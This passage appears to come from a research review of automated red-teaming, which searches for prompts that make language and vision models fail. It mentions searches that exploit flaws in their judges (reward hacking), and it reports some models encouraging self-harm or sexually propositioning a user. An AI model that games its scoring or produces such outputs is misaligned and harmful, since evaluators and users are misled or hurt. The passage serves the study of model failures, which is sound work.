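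The inequality holds because a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean. Suppose the proposal model writes answer A half the time and answer B half the time, while the target writes A once in 10,000 responses and B once in a million. The ratios *p*/*q* are 0.0002 and 0.000002, and their geometric mean is 0.00002, so the target shows the behaviour at least once in 50,000 responses. The true rate is at least the sum of the target's rates for A and B, about one in 9,900, so the bound is about five times too low. If the proposal model wrote A 99 per cent of the time, matching A's share of the target's A and B answers, the bound would be almost exact.

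The reward can be based on the probability the target assigns to A and B, so the target doesn't have to write either one. A prompt that raises this probability from one in a million to one in 50,000 gets a noticeably higher reward. The calculation requires access to the target's probabilities, which companies often withhold. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) lists this need for internal access as a drawback of the method and proposes a simpler search over categories of prompt. It also argues that searches that start from set scenarios and refine them step by step may explore less broadly.

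Transluce's bound also covers how strongly an answer shows the behaviour. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the laboratory, investigator models trained with this bound found ordinary-seeming prompts that sometimes led open models to encourage self-harm. The models tested came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

The bound applies to one prompt at a time. Schwettmann notes that these methods do not show how likely such situations are in real use, which would require user data or realistic simulations of users. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues instead concern the worst prompt in a large random sample. The bound also depends on what the judge classifies as the behaviour, so a faulty judge can make the bound too high.

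### Whether the input is still ordinary

A question written to make a model fail may not be one that people would ask or find easy. Jain and colleagues did not alter their photographs, but the questions became longer and more indirect as training went on. Early questions named an object, while later ones described it by features such as a "surface sprinkled with granular elements". One question is which traffic light is immediately left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it. Compass directions have no clear meaning in a photograph, and many people would need to read the question twice.

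Jain and colleagues present such questions as evidence of a more thorough search because the questions combine several skills. But they define a valid question as "non-compositional", so the verifier arguably should have rejected the traffic-light question. A better test is to have people answer the questions without seeing the target's answers. If people are nearly always right, the target's failures are natural adversarial examples, but if people often disagree, the questioner has mostly learned to write confusing questions.

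Some machine-written prompts to chat models look more like ordinary ones. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of strange behaviour that automated searches had found in six open-weight models. In one prompt, a user who has spent three hours scrubbing a kitchen floor complains of getting dirty and asks for the best grout cleaner. A model called Inkling recommended one and then propositioned the user sexually. In another case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 had similarly switched languages.

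The grout question is plausible, but in it the user also describes being on hands and knees and "a total mess". A search that keeps whatever wording triggers the behaviour will tend to accumulate suggestive phrases like these. Removing them one at a time would show whether the model misreads a plain complaint about housework or reacts to an unusual concentration of hints. Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many responses to each pattern and found that some behaviours appeared in 1 per cent of responses and others consistently. The researchers don't yet know what causes these behaviours.

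Researchers can also compare machine-written prompts with real ones. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes models trained or prompted to write in the style of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Individually, their prompts were harder to tell from real ones. But when an automated auditor called Petri used them in long conversations, the full transcripts were still just as easy to identify as artificial. The researchers blame the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations. These problems matter less for natural adversarial examples, most of which need only one harmless question.

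A search can also look for whole tasks that a model fails, so that the result doesn't depend on the exact wording of one prompt. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) reports hundreds of tasks that leading models systematically failed. It found, for example, that Claude Sonnet 3.5 associated quantum computing too strongly with artificial general intelligence.

### Checking that the right answer has not changed

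In *VLTEST*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) avoid some of these problems by starting from a picture and question whose answer is already known. They edit the picture, reword the question, or both, and look for changes that make the target's answer wrong. The edited pictures are not natural adversarial examples in the strict sense, but the checks would also suit a search for natural ones.

An edit may change the right answer, so a different answer from the target model is not necessarily an error. A judge model therefore first compares the new input with the original and decides whether the known answer still applies, without seeing the target's answer. It then judges that answer. In tests on eight models, the judge confirmed 81.7 per cent of the suspected failures. People who checked a sample of the confirmed failures agreed with 88.8 to 94.6 per cent of them, depending on the experiment.

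Some failures occur only when both the picture and the wording are edited. To identify them, Duan and colleagues test four versions: neither edit, the picture edit alone, the wording edit alone, and both together. Editing software can alter small details of a picture just by processing it, so all four versions use a processed picture. A failure counts as joint only if the target model gets the first three versions right and the known answer applies to all four. This rule excluded 22.5 per cent of the suspected joint failures.

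Even a confirmed joint failure may be just the sum of two separate effects. The *margin* is the log probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. If the margin starts at 3, and the picture edit lowers it by 2 and the rewording by 1.5, adding the two effects predicts a margin of −0.5, which is an error. If each edit lowered it by only 1, the predicted margin would be 1, and a failure would mean that the edits interact. Where the models' scores were available, Duan and colleagues found that 16.5 per cent of the joint failures were interactions. Adding the two effects accounts for the rest, as it roughly does for distance and requirement in the car-wash question.

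### A teacher that keeps a catalogue

A strong model can also search for a weak one's errors without further training, by keeping a catalogue of the weak model's known weaknesses. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as a teacher to examine a 460-million-parameter model meant for phones. The teacher reads the catalogue, writes questions about a picture to target those weaknesses, and grades the small model's answers. After each round, it groups the new failures and rewrites the catalogue.

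The pictures come from several sources, and the method chooses source *s* with a probability proportional to

ε/|*S*| + (1 − ε) · *r*ₛ

where |*S*| is the number of sources, *r*ₛ is the failure rate on source *s* so far, and ε is 0.35. With ten sources, one with a failure rate of 60 per cent gets a weight of 0.035 + 0.39 = 0.425, and one with no failures gets 0.035. The method therefore spends most of its effort where errors are common but never abandons a source entirely.

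People supplied the first entries in the catalogue. The teacher rewrote all of them and added categories the first entries had not covered, including hallucination, refusals and nonsensical arithmetic. Hashmi and colleagues describe this as going beyond human expectations. But hallucinations and refusals are among the best-known faults of such models, so their absence from the first entries is more a sign that the list was incomplete than that people could not have found them.

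In all four areas tested, training the small model on examples aimed at the failures in the catalogue improved it more than training it on the same amount of general data. This suggests that many of the diagnosed weaknesses were real, although it doesn't confirm any single entry.

### When the verifier has the same blind spot

Every method here depends on a model to judge what counts as an error. Like DASH's detector, that model can miss errors it shares with the target and report errors that aren't there. Training makes both problems worse because the questioner is rewarded for false reports but not for shared errors, so it learns to ask more questions that produce the former and fewer that produce the latter.

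The risk is greatest when the verifier and the target are related. Jain and colleagues' training verifier came from the same Qwen family as their targets. Scoring the finished questions with Gemini can expose some of the false failures, but it cannot recover errors that the verifier and targets share, because the questioner has already learned to avoid the questions that would reveal them. In *WeirdChat*, the judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models tested.

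*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* acknowledges that using a language model as verifier invites *reward hacking*, where the search exploits flaws in the scoring. In *WeirdChat*, for example, the first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the search exploited that mistake. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label what the searches found, and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched theirs. This works well against false alarms but is less likely to reveal what the judge misses, because people saw only transcripts the search had found.

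A verifier that is only larger than the target may have learned the same shortcuts from similar data, so giving it information that the target lacks is more reliable. Duan and colleagues give their judge the known answer to the original question. When Hashmi and colleagues write training examples, they likewise keep the trusted answer fixed and discard any teacher output that disagrees with it. They also require the teacher's repeated answers to match, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. However, relying on known answers keeps the search close to questions that somebody has already labelled.

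As with DASH's detector, people can measure what a verifier misses by checking answers it marked as correct. The questions should come from the questioner before it is trained, because training steers it away from questions whose wrong answers the verifier misses.
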